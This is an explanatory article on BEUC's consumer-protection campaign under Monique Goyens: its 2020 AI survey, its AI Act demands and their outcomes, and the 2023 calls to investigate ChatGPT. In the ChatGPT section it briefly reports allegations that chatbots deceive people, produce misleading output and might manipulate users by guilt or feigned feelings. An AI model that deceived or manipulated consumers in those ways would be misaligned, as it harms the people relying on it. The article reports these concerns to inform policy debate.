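# Monique Goyens and BEUC: Consumer Protection Demands for the EU AI Act and ChatGPT

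## Monique Goyens, BEUC and the 2020 survey of consumers on AI

Monique Goyens is a Belgian lawyer who led BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, from 2007 until June 2024. BEUC is a Brussels umbrella group of national consumer organisations and lobbies European Union (EU) institutions on their behalf. In her last years there, the EU wrote its first law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and legislators adopted in 2024. BEUC wanted the law to give consumers rights they could enforce. After OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became popular, BEUC also asked authorities in 2023 to investigate it under existing law, and it campaigned for liability rules that would let people harmed by AI win compensation. Its early evidence of what consumers wanted came from a survey of about 11,500 people in nine countries, published in September 2020.

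### Goyens's career

Goyens earned a master's degree in law (LLM) at the Catholic University of Louvain. In *When I was a student I got the consumer law virus* (2021), an interview with the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, she said she had asked a professor to recommend her for an internship at the Commission. He offered her a job at Louvain's Consumer Law Research Centre instead. By her account, he was one of fewer than ten professors of consumer law in Europe. She started at the centre in 1982. She was later Secretary General of the University Commission for Development and moved to BEUC in 2007, according to *Monique Goyens*, a biography by the think tank CERRE.

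Through her job, Goyens sat on many advisory bodies, most of which had little to do with AI. Encompass' *Monique Goyens* lists her roles as chair of Finance Watch, a public interest association on finance, and EU co-chair of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of EU and US consumer groups. OECD's *Monique Goyens* includes two appointments more closely related to AI, one to an expert group on online disinformation in 2018 and the other to a sub-group on artificial intelligence, connected products and product safety in 2020. Since retiring, she has joined the board of the environmental group Transport & Environment.

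Her farewell essay, which BEUC published on its blog in September 2024, is mostly about patience. As a young researcher in 1984, she announced that she would not retire before the EU had a system of collective redress (court actions on behalf of many consumers at once). The directive came in 2020. She advised colleagues to send policymakers less material, time it better, and start again with new officials after each election. She also complained of lobbyists who use "undocumented figures and baseless claims", and wrote that consumer groups should answer them by being polite, constructive and well documented, which is a fair standard for BEUC's own survey.

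Agustín Reyna, a lawyer who had worked at BEUC since 2010, took over as Director General on 15 June 2024. Goyens stayed until the end of October to help with the handover, as BEUC had announced.

### What BEUC is and who pays for it

Consumer groups from the six countries of the European Economic Community founded BEUC in 1962. It now has 42 member organisations from 31 countries and more than 50 staff, according to BEUC's *Who we are*. In May 2024, shortly before Goyens left, CEER's *Monique Goyens* (2024) put the membership at 46 organisations from 32 countries. BEUC does not take complaints from individual consumers, who go to its national members instead. It works with officials, and its *Annual report 2024* counts 169 meetings with Commission staff that year, plus eight with directors-general or their deputies and one with a Commissioner.

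BEUC's income in 2024 was €6.8 million. According to its *Financial Information*, 35.2% came from an EU operating grant, 29.9% from foundation-funded projects, 27.6% from membership fees, 4.5% from EU-funded projects and 2.8% from other sources. Full members pay 0.45% of their own income, so the larger ones pay most of the fees. BEUC accepts no corporate money.

The EU supplies about 40% of the budget of BEUC, a group that exists to lobby it. BEUC published the 2020 survey report under an EU grant while the Commission was preparing its AI proposal, and the findings supported the case for a new law, which is a reason to read the report with some care. BEUC still criticised the proposal when it appeared. In BEUC's *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), Goyens said that the proposal "misses the mark when it comes to protecting consumers".

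### How an EU law is made, and what redress means

Normally, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each settle their own position on the text. Negotiators from both meet with the Commission to agree on a single version, in talks known as trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must each approve the result. A group like BEUC can press for changes at every stage, but changes it won in Parliament may be dropped in the trilogues. The finished law may be a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which each state must write into its own law.

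Redress is how a harmed person obtains a remedy. *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), BEUC's position paper on the AI Act, used the word for complaints to the company, complaints to a national authority, and court actions that could end in compensation, including for non-financial harm. It also covered collective redress. Few people will sue over a small loss, but a consumer organisation can sue on behalf of thousands of them together. The Representative Actions Directive, the 2020 law that Goyens had waited for, allows this only for breaches of the laws listed in its annex, so BEUC wanted the AI Act on that list.

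### Who spoke for BEUC on AI

Goyens commented publicly on the survey in 2020 and on the Commission's proposal in 2021. Her deputy, Ursula Pachl, made BEUC's later statements on liability, ChatGPT and the trilogues, while Goyens still ran the organisation. Pachl had joined BEUC as a legal officer in 1998, became Deputy Director General in 2010 and oversaw its work on digital rights, consumer rights and enforcement, according to BEUC (2024), so AI fell within her brief. Fortune (2023) quoted her when BEUC called for an investigation of ChatGPT that March. She also wrote the letter to consumer authorities that RTÉ reported, and BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) quoted her in June, when consumer groups from 14 countries took up the matter. She left at the end of April 2024, some weeks before Goyens handed over.

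### What the survey asked and found

Consumer groups in nine countries ran the survey in November and December 2019. According to BEUC's full report, *Artificial Intelligence*, a market research company put 22 questions online to just over 1,000 people in each of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and to 1,500 in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. It selected them by age, gender and region, and each sample was weighted by those factors and by education to match the national population. A postal questionnaire also went out in the first four countries. The Belgian consumer organisation Test Achats analysed the answers.

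Respondents thought more highly of what AI might do than of the AI they had used. Asked about services based on "machine calculations", 91% said it would be somewhat or very useful to have them predict traffic accidents, 87% said the same about predicting their health problems, and 81% about predicting their financial problems. Among services people had already encountered, 78% saw some or a lot of added value in route suggestions for car journeys, but about 45% saw none in home virtual assistants and 44% saw none in personalised content and advertising on shopping sites.

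The figures BEUC later used most came from the questions about risks and rights. It reported these figures separately for two groups of countries.

| Share who agreed or strongly agreed | Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain | Denmark, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions | 64% | 52% |
| AI will lead to more abuse of personal data | 60% | 45% |
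| It is unclear who is accountable if AI is not secure or causes harm | 60% | 49% |
| Governments use AI to control citizens | 57% | 44% |
| AI will lead to unfair discrimination | 51% | 37% |
| Consumers should be well informed when they deal with an automatic decision system | 82% | 71% |
| Users should have the right to say "no" to automated decisions | 77% | 66% |

In every country, fewer than 20% felt that current rules could adequately protect them from the harm AI might do. In the two groups, 57% and 56% had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI.

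Goyens said in the press release, BEUC's *Survey* (2020), that consumers believed AI could bring benefits but also that "it is not delivering yet". Legislators, she said, should take consumers' worries about manipulation and discrimination seriously. She called existing consumer, privacy and liability rules "simply not fit for purpose" and said new EU rules were "urgently needed". She also said consumer organisations should tell people which AI products were useful, safe and legal.

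BEUC's weakest inference is from the survey answers to its conclusion about the law. By its own count, 43% of respondents were ill-informed about AI or had never heard of it. The answers are good evidence that people felt unprotected and wanted a say over automated decisions, but they cannot show whether data protection or liability law had gaps. That is a legal question, which BEUC argued separately in its position papers.

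### How far the figures can be trusted

The table has two columns because the two groups had different answer options. People in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden could reply "no opinion" to these statements, but the postal questionnaire in the other four countries did not offer that option. Agreement is 11 to 15 percentage points higher in those four countries on every line. Some of that gap may come from the questionnaire, though it is impossible to tell how much, and Belgians, Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards may also have been more worried. The report lists only four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", yet on government control 57% of the four-country group agreed and 17% disagreed, which leaves 26% unexplained.

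BEUC's report separated the groups more carefully than the press release, which stated that "more than two thirds" wanted the right to refuse automated decisions. That is true of all respondents together, but the five-country figure is 66%, just under two thirds.

Some of the statements also combine two claims. One was that AI can be hazardous and should be banned by authorities. Two thirds of the four-country group agreed, but a person might think AI hazardous without wanting a ban, or might have read the statement as applying only to hazardous AI. For the other five countries, the report gives the share who disagreed (18%) but not the share who agreed. The accountability statement has the same fault to a lesser degree, since insecure AI and harmful AI are different things.

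Two claims in the press release go further than the data. Goyens said a majority did not trust AI tools "such as smart watches or voice assistants" to protect their privacy. For wearables, the report puts low trust at 50% in one group and 45% in the other, so there is a clear majority only if "medium" trust counts as distrust. According to the release, 41% of respondents had experienced bad service in the information given with automated loan proposals. That can hardly be a share of everyone asked, because the most common automated service in the survey, product purchase proposals, had reached only 18% of people.

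BEUC made a plainer error a year later. A box in its October 2021 position paper said that 64% and 52% of respondents agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions "and abuse personal data". Those percentages are for manipulation alone. The figures for data abuse are 60% and 45%, and BEUC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an infographic on the same survey, had reported the two separately. The difference is small in the first group, but in the second it turns a minority into a majority. The paper's main text correctly gives 64% for manipulation alone, so the error looks like careless editing rather than a change of argument.

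The survey's main limitation is its age. The fieldwork ended almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when AI for consumers meant voice assistants, recommendations and route planners. For comparison, the Consumer Empowerment Project's *Consumer Digital Empowerment Index* (2025) surveyed 18,015 internet users in the same nine countries and Bulgaria in September 2025. Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, coordinated the research and Google paid for it, though the report states that Google had no control over the findings. By then, 51% of respondents were using generative AI at least occasionally, and 41% thought AI had improved their daily lives, while 11% thought the opposite.

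Consumers were still worried in the 2025 survey, in which 69% were concerned about AI manipulating public opinion, as distinct from purchases, and 62% saw a threat to privacy. Only 37% trusted public authorities to enforce the rules on companies that use AI. The question closest in wording to the earlier survey was on unfair discrimination. A version of the *Consumer Digital Empowerment Index* (2025) with fuller chart labels reports that 34% agreed, 22% disagreed and 44% answered "don't know". That level of agreement is close to the 37% found in 2019 in the countries where people could decline to give an opinion, and well below the 51% in the others. The samples differ, so the match may be partly luck, but at least for discrimination, the lower of BEUC's two figures seems safer to quote.

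## Consumer rights and redress in the AI Act, from proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. BEUC wanted the law to set binding rules for more kinds of AI and to give people a way to challenge a decision and win compensation.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission sorted AI by risk. It proposed to ban four practices: manipulation by subliminal techniques, exploitation of children and disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. Companies could sell high-risk systems only if they met requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system was high-risk if it was part of certain regulated products or had a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Those responsible for chatbots,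 deepfakes and a few other systems would have to tell people that AI was involved. For all other AI, the Commission wanted to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

In its October 2021 position paper, BEUC argued that the proposed AI Act left consumers out. Many of the duties concerned "users", but the proposal defined a user as anyone using an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that used AI to assess a loan application was therefore the user. The developer had to explain the system to the bank, but no one had to explain it to the applicant. BEUC wanted the law to define "consumer" as well.

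The proposal's high-risk category excluded most of the AI that people encounter in daily life, including virtual assistants, smart meters, connected toys and the systems that determine what appears in a social media feed. It also excluded AI that sets insurance prices. BEUC also noted that the proposal would stop national governments from adding their own restrictions, even on systems for which the EU set almost no rules.

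The ban on manipulation covered only techniques that people do not consciously notice, that were intended to distort their behaviour, and that caused physical or psychological harm, not financial loss. BEUC's examples of what the ban missed were an insurer that raises prices for customers who seem unlikely to switch, and a system that exploits a gambling addiction. BEUC also wanted the company, not the consumer, to carry the burden of proof in disputes over the bans.

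BEUC's argument was stronger on insurance than on manipulation. EU law on unfair commercial practices already covered many ways of misleading or pressuring people into a purchase, and it did not require proof of intent, as BEUC pointed out. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission relied on consumer and data protection law to deal with manipulation that fell outside the ban. It had also given consumers some protection by putting credit scoring on the high-risk list.

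Goyens responded on the day of the proposal, 21 April 2021, in a BEUC press release that also cited the 2020 survey. She gave the example of AI that sets how much a person pays for insurance. She said regulators should supervise such a system strictly, and the customer should at least "be able to know how a decision is taken" and be able to contest it. She wanted people to be able to trust any AI product, whether its risk was high, medium or low, and to have "enforceable rights" if something went wrong.

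### The steps to redress in BEUC's paper

BEUC found no means of redress in the proposal, so its October paper included a full set:

1. The company tells the consumer that a system is automated, how it works and what it is for, such as ranking offers or tailoring prices. On request, it explains how the system reached its result.
2. If the decision has a significant impact, the consumer can object to it and ask for a human to intervene.
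3. The consumer can complain to the company, which has to respond within a short time, or to a national authority.
4. The consumer can go to court over a breach of the AI Act and claim compensation.
5. A consumer organisation can do these things on the person's behalf. It can also act in the general interest, without a mandate from any individual.
6. A consumer organisation can bring a collective action, either to stop an illegal practice or to win compensation for everyone it harmed.

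BEUC called collective actions consumers' "only realistic possibility to seek justice", because individuals know too little about the systems to sue alone. The Commission had already proposed to bring the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, under the Representative Actions Directive, so BEUC was partly asking for the AI Act to be treated the same way.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already lets people contest certain decisions and ask for human intervention, but only if the decision is fully automated and uses personal data. BEUC wanted these rights to apply whether or not personal data was involved.

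### One insurance refusal under three versions of the law

Suppose a man applies for life insurance and an algorithm turns him down. The Commission's proposal did not include insurance on its high-risk list, so the insurer would owe him nothing under the AI Act beyond what it had volunteered in a code of conduct. He could turn to the GDPR, but if an employee had approved the algorithm's recommendation, the insurer could argue that the decision was not fully automated.

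Under BEUC's version of the AI Act, an applicant refused by an insurer's AI system could find out why, object, and have a person review his application. If that failed, he could complain to the insurer or an authority, or sue for compensation. If the same system had wrongly refused thousands of people, a consumer organisation could sue on behalf of all of them.

The final Act gives him part of this. Life insurance is on the high-risk list, so the insurer must tell him that it used a high-risk AI system. If the refusal affects him significantly, he can ask the insurer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. He can complain to a market surveillance authority, which for an insurer is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority must take his complaint into account but does not have to settle his case. He still depends on the GDPR for human review and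 on other laws for compensation. A consumer organisation can bring a collective action if the insurer has breached the Act.

BEUC's November 2022 leaflet, *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*, gives the example of Barbara, a Dutch driver who is quoted more for car insurance because she lives in a deprived neighbourhood. BEUC wanted Annex III to cover systems like this, but the final list includes only life and health insurance, so Barbara gets no explanation under the Act. Felix, also in the leaflet, is one of thousands refused a credit card because a credit bureau's AI relied on faulty data. BEUC complained that they could not sue together, and the final Act fixed that.

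### The 2023 negotiations

Parliament's position of June 2023 contained much of what BEUC wanted. Article 68a gave people a right to complain to a national authority, and Article 68b gave them a right to go to court if the authority failed to do its job. Article 68c gave them a right to an explanation, and Article 68d allowed collective redress. In *AI Act* (2023), BEUC's letter of 2 October, Pachl and her colleague Maryant Fernandez urged negotiators to keep all four, along with a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is in use. These minimum demands did not include the right to object or the right to individual compensation, both prominent in 2021.

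The letter also defended the Commission's original proposal to treat every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The negotiators were considering a filter that would let developers decide that their own system was not high-risk. BEUC and more than 100 other organisations had warned that less responsible developers would use the filter as a loophole. The argument for it was that Annex III lists broad areas, so it would also cover trivial tools, such as software that only sorts incoming documents.

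The hardest dispute was over ChatGPT and the foundation models behind such systems. BEUC supported Parliament, which wanted specific rules for all of them. BEUC warned in the letter that if the rules applied only to high-risk uses, ChatGPT and chatbots like Replika "would hardly be regulated". It also opposed limiting the rules to large companies, arguing that consumers do not care whether the company that harmed them is large or small, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

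More than 150 executives from companies including Renault, Siemens and Heineken thought Parliament had already gone too far. In an open letter in June 2023, they warned that heavy regulation of foundation models would damage Europe's competitiveness and drive innovative companies abroad. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply a model, not in the model itself.

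BEUC argued well against a limit based on company size, though it did not address the cost of compliance for small developers. Its answer to the three governments was less complete. ChatGPT is itself an application, so lawmakers could have regulated chatbots without regulating the underlying models. But general chatbots were not on the high-risk list, and a code without sanctions would have given their users little protection.

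### Demands and outcomes

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The table compares BEUC's main demands with the final Act, and the dates in it reflect the changes made in 2026.

| BEUC's demand | Final AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban manipulation that causes economic harm | Article 5 bans manipulation that causes "significant harm", which can be financial | February 2025 |
| Ban social scoring by companies | Article 5 covers companies as well as authorities | February 2025 |
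| Treat all listed uses as high-risk | Article 6(3) exempts minor uses, but never systems that profile people | December 2027 |
| Add insurance to the high-risk list | Annex III includes life and health insurance only | December 2027 |
| Tell people about high-risk systems | Article 26(11), for decisions about individuals | December 2027 |
| Explain individual decisions | Article 86, for most high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026, but see below |
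| Right to object and to human intervention | Not in the Act | – |
| Right to complain to an authority | Article 85 | August 2026 |
| Right to take the authority to court | Not in the Act | – |
| Individual right to compensation | Not in the Act | – |
| Collective redress | Article 110 | July 2026 |
| Rules for all generative AI, whatever the developer's size | Articles 53 to 55 cover all general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | August 2025 |

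BEUC gained more on manipulation than the table shows. Article 5 now covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. It applies when a system distorts people's behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. It also protects people from systems that exploit their social or economic situation. However, the harm must be significant, so a small overcharge is unlikely to qualify.

The filter remained in the final Act, but it probably matters less for consumers than BEUC feared. A developer can use it if, for example, a system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Developers cannot use it for systems that profile people, and an insurer or bank probably could not assess an applicant's risk without profiling them.

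The negotiators compromised on general-purpose models. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold therefore depends on the model rather than the size of the company, as BEUC had wanted.

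BEUC was still disappointed. In its *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (9 December 2023), Pachl called the consumer protections "underwhelming". She complained that virtual assistants and AI-powered toys would escape serious regulation, and that lawmakers relied too much on companies' goodwill. BEUC also objected that emotion recognition remained legal in most settings and that no independent body would have to audit the models behind ChatGPT. Pachl welcomed the ban on social scoring and the right to go to court as a group. She also said that "insurance using AI is considered high-risk", which is broader than the final list of high-risk uses. The institutions had announced the deal only hours earlier, and the text was unfinished.

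### The AI omnibus

The high-risk rules for uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament and the Council approved the final version in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The original Act had a similar exemption, but more systems will qualify because the rules start later. For example, an insurer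 that installed a system in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design would never have to explain a refusal under the AI Act.

As of December 2026, consumers have several of the tools that BEUC asked for but few opportunities to use them. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply yet. People can complain to an authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but only over the parts of the Act in force. These include the bans and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on the same day, according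 to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The omnibus also added protections. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. By that date, developers of generative AI that was on the market before August had to start marking its output as artificial.

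Parliament and the Council made the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for complaints about ChatGPT and similar products in place of national authorities. This applies where one company develops both the chatbot and its model. The AI Office may investigate after a consumer complains, but it has no deadline for responding. If a national authority asks it to act, it must answer within four months.

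Reyna, Goyens's successor, criticised the deal on 7 May 2026. In BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), he said that it "rolls back key consumer protections" and that a rushed process had made the law more complex. BEUC objected to the delay, to the removal of machinery from most of the Act, and to privileges for larger companies. It also objected to a new Commission power to limit some obligations where other EU laws offer equal protection. It was pleased that toys and medical devices stayed in the Act.

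Some of these objections are overstated. BEUC wrote of "uncontrolled processing" of sensitive personal data, but under the omnibus companies may use such data only to detect and correct bias, only where strictly necessary, and must delete it afterwards. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into a separate law by August 2028. BEUC's objection about registration is better supported. Developers who use the Article 6(3) filter must still register their systems in an EU database, but they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons, so consumer groups can no longer read one. Authorities can ask for the full assessment.

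The official reason for the delay was that companies and governments were not ready. According to the preamble to the omnibus, late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were among those who welcomed the extra time.

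Others thought the omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they only bought time.

There was a real problem with the standards, which tell companies in technical detail how to meet the high-risk requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

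## The 2023 calls to investigate ChatGPT under existing law

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while lawmakers were still working on the AI Act. BEUC asked authorities to investigate the chatbot under the laws they already enforced rather than wait for the new one. It made this request publicly on 30 March 2023, by letter in April and through its national members in June.

### The call of 30 March

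In BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), Pachl pointed to the "massive take-up" of ChatGPT within a few months. She said that waiting for the AI Act, which would take effect "years from now", was "not good enough". She was right about the timing, as the Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied only since August 2026.

Pachl wanted EU and national authorities for consumer protection, data protection and public safety to investigate ChatGPT immediately. They already had laws they could apply. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside the EU. Consumer law bans misleading commercial practices whatever technology a company uses, and product safety law requires consumer products to be safe.

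On the same day, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US civil society group, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CAIDP alleged that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, put consumers, privacy and public safety at risk, in particular by deceiving people and perpetuating biases. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reports that CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment until safeguards were in place. BEUC had called for an investigation but did not ask for a halt. CAIDP also wanted independent assessments before and after each launch, and an easier way to report incidents.

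BEUC timed its call deliberately and presented it as a response to the complaint, and Meyer described the two as part of a coordinated effort. BEUC also took its allegations from the complaint. Pachl cited CAIDP's concerns but did not name a consumer who had been harmed or a rule that OpenAI had broken, so authorities had a reason to investigate ChatGPT but would have to build the case themselves.

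BEUC was also asking authorities to rely on laws that it considered inadequate. Goyens had said so when BEUC published its 2020 survey, and BEUC described chatbots in its March statement as "not sufficiently regulated" until the AI Act applied. An inadequate law can still cover some harms, but BEUC did not say then which ones it thought existing law could address.

### The April letters

BEUC was more specific in its *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems*, published on 24 April 2023 and addressed to the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network and the Commission. The CPC network consists of the national authorities that enforce EU consumer law across borders. They can ask each other for information or enforcement, check many websites at once in a "sweep", and act together against a company that harms consumers in several countries. They can also fine a company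 and order it to stop an illegal practice.

Pachl asked the network to investigate the risks urgently, identify where these systems were in use and explore what remedies were needed, according to RTÉ's *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*. BEUC was mainly concerned that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, which could mislead consumers and result in deceptive advertising. It considered children and young people especially vulnerable.

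Designated consumer groups can send the CPC network a formal "external alert" about a suspected breach. Authorities do not have to act on these alerts, according to the European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024), though they have followed up many. The Commission wrote that BEUC "alerted" the network in 2023 to airlines' carbon compensation schemes, recycling claims on water bottles and Meta's paid subscriptions, but it described the ChatGPT letter only as a call for action. This suggests the letter was not a formal alert, perhaps because BEUC had no specific infringement to report.

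BEUC sent a second letter to the Consumer Safety Network, in which national product safety authorities and the Commission exchange information. It asked the network to share information about chatbots and investigate their safety risks. The network's national members can take a product off the market, though the network itself cannot. Product safety law did not fit chatbots well, because the directive then in force, from 2001, was written mainly for physical goods. A new regulation replaced it in December 2024.

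### The national appeals of 20 June

On 20 June, consumer groups across Europe took the same request to their national authorities for consumer protection, data protection and product safety, asking them to start urgent investigations and enforce existing law. These authorities could open cases and impose penalties themselves. Pachl, quoted by BEUC, now argued explicitly that the laws applied to all products and services, "be they AI-powered or not".

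BEUC announced that 14 countries took part, but the European Commission counted 13, which is the right number for appeals to authorities. BEUC lists groups from the Czech Republic, Denmark, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. The fourteenth country was France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the campaign by publishing an article to warn consumers.

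Ten of the 13 countries are EU members, and Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway are not. Some accounts wrongly placed all 13 in the EU, including Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* and *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection*, a written question in which the Italian MEP Gianantonio Da Re (2023) asked the Commission how it would protect people from AI.

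US groups in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), the network Goyens had co-chaired, joined the calls by writing to President Joe Biden, according to TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*. They asked him to ensure existing laws were enforced and to support new rules to fill the gaps.

### "Ghost in the machine"

The groups timed their appeals to coincide with the publication of the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report on the harms of generative AI. The council is a publicly funded, independent organisation and a member of BEUC. Because BEUC contributed to the report, it presents the campaign's case more fully but does not independently confirm it.

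The Norwegian group sorted the harms into nine categories: concentrated power and lack of accountability, inaccurate output, manipulation, bias, loss of privacy, security weaknesses, the automation of human tasks, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Some of its examples were real incidents. Meta released a public demo of its science model Galactica in November 2022 and soon withdrew it because the model produced errors and biased text. Meta's LLaMa, which it had offered only to approved researchers, leaked onto a public message board in March 2023. In its summary of the report, BEUC added that image generators sexualised women, particularly women of colour, much more often than men.

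Other examples were predictions. A chatbot might give a patient wrong medical advice, or scammers might use one to write convincing messages in bulk. The manipulation example was partly observed and partly predicted. Text generators already wrote in the first person, used emojis and produced sentences suggesting that they had feelings. A chatbot could plausibly go further and make people feel guilty or persuade them to pay for something, but BEUC's summary gave no case of this.

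The Norwegian group called the existing rules a "patchwork" of data protection, consumer, product safety and competition law, along with rules on content moderation and liability. Data protection law applies most directly to the use of people's posts and photographs as training data. Consumer law is best suited to chatbots that mislead customers, and product safety law to chatbots that endanger them. None of these laws deals directly with several other classes of harm, such as environmental damage.

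The report also shows why a law can be difficult to enforce even where it applies. One company may assemble the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public, so an authority must work out which of them is responsible. Enforcement also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI and Midjourney keep theirs on servers they control and can restrict access, whereas anyone can download the image generator Stable Diffusion and run it at home. An order to change a service is therefore much easier to enforce against OpenAI than against the developer of an open model.

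The main demand was that authorities enforce existing law immediately. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), its digital policy director Finn Myrstad said that many of the problems "can be tackled using the laws we already have". The council also wanted enforcement agencies to have enough money and expertise, and it called for new legislation where existing law fell short.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

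Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on the same day that BEUC made its first call, but it opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). The Court of Rome set out the course of the case in its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | ChatGPT suffers a data breach |
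| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and orders changes, including an information campaign |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority formally recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign |
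| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine if OpenAI guarantees the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

The Garante had found five violations. It said OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for using personal data to train its models, and had not informed people properly. OpenAI also had no system for checking users' ages and had not run the information campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

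The court annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main office. OpenAI's has been in Ireland since February 2024. The Garante had sent Ireland the files on continuing violations, but argued that it could still punish those that had ended before then. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first has already made its final decision.

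The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, so she neither confirmed nor rejected the violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) includes the view that the violations were difficult to contest, but no court has tested that view. The Garante has removed the decision from its website, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the removal as temporary. There is no public sign of a further appeal, though one cannot be ruled out.

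*Establish, Then Escape?*, a 2026 commentary on the judgment, raises a serious objection. Ireland's powers come from OpenAI's Irish establishment, but the violations at the launch of ChatGPT happened before it existed. If Ireland cannot punish them either, no authority can. Another company might then escape a fine by opening an EU office shortly before the decision. The 2019 opinion supports the judge on where a pending case should go but leaves open whether Ireland could punish the earlier conduct, which the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

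### Other investigations

Data protection authorities elsewhere also opened inquiries in spring 2023. On 13 April, France's authority began examining five complaints, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). Spain's authority opened its inquiry the same day. Poland's opened a case after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about false biographical details.

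In Germany, the commissioner for Baden-Württemberg asked OpenAI about its data and purposes. According to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023), he was concerned that the questions people type into ChatGPT could reveal their political or religious interests, family circumstances or sex lives.

The European Data Protection Board created a task force in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations. Its May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views", while the investigations were still open. By March 2026 no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. This is partly because of the GDPR's one-stop shop. The Tribunale di Roma noted that other authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

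BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* notes that the US FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI's data collection in 2023. This followed CAIDP's complaint, but the complaint may not have caused it. The investigation does not appear to have led to a published finding against the company.

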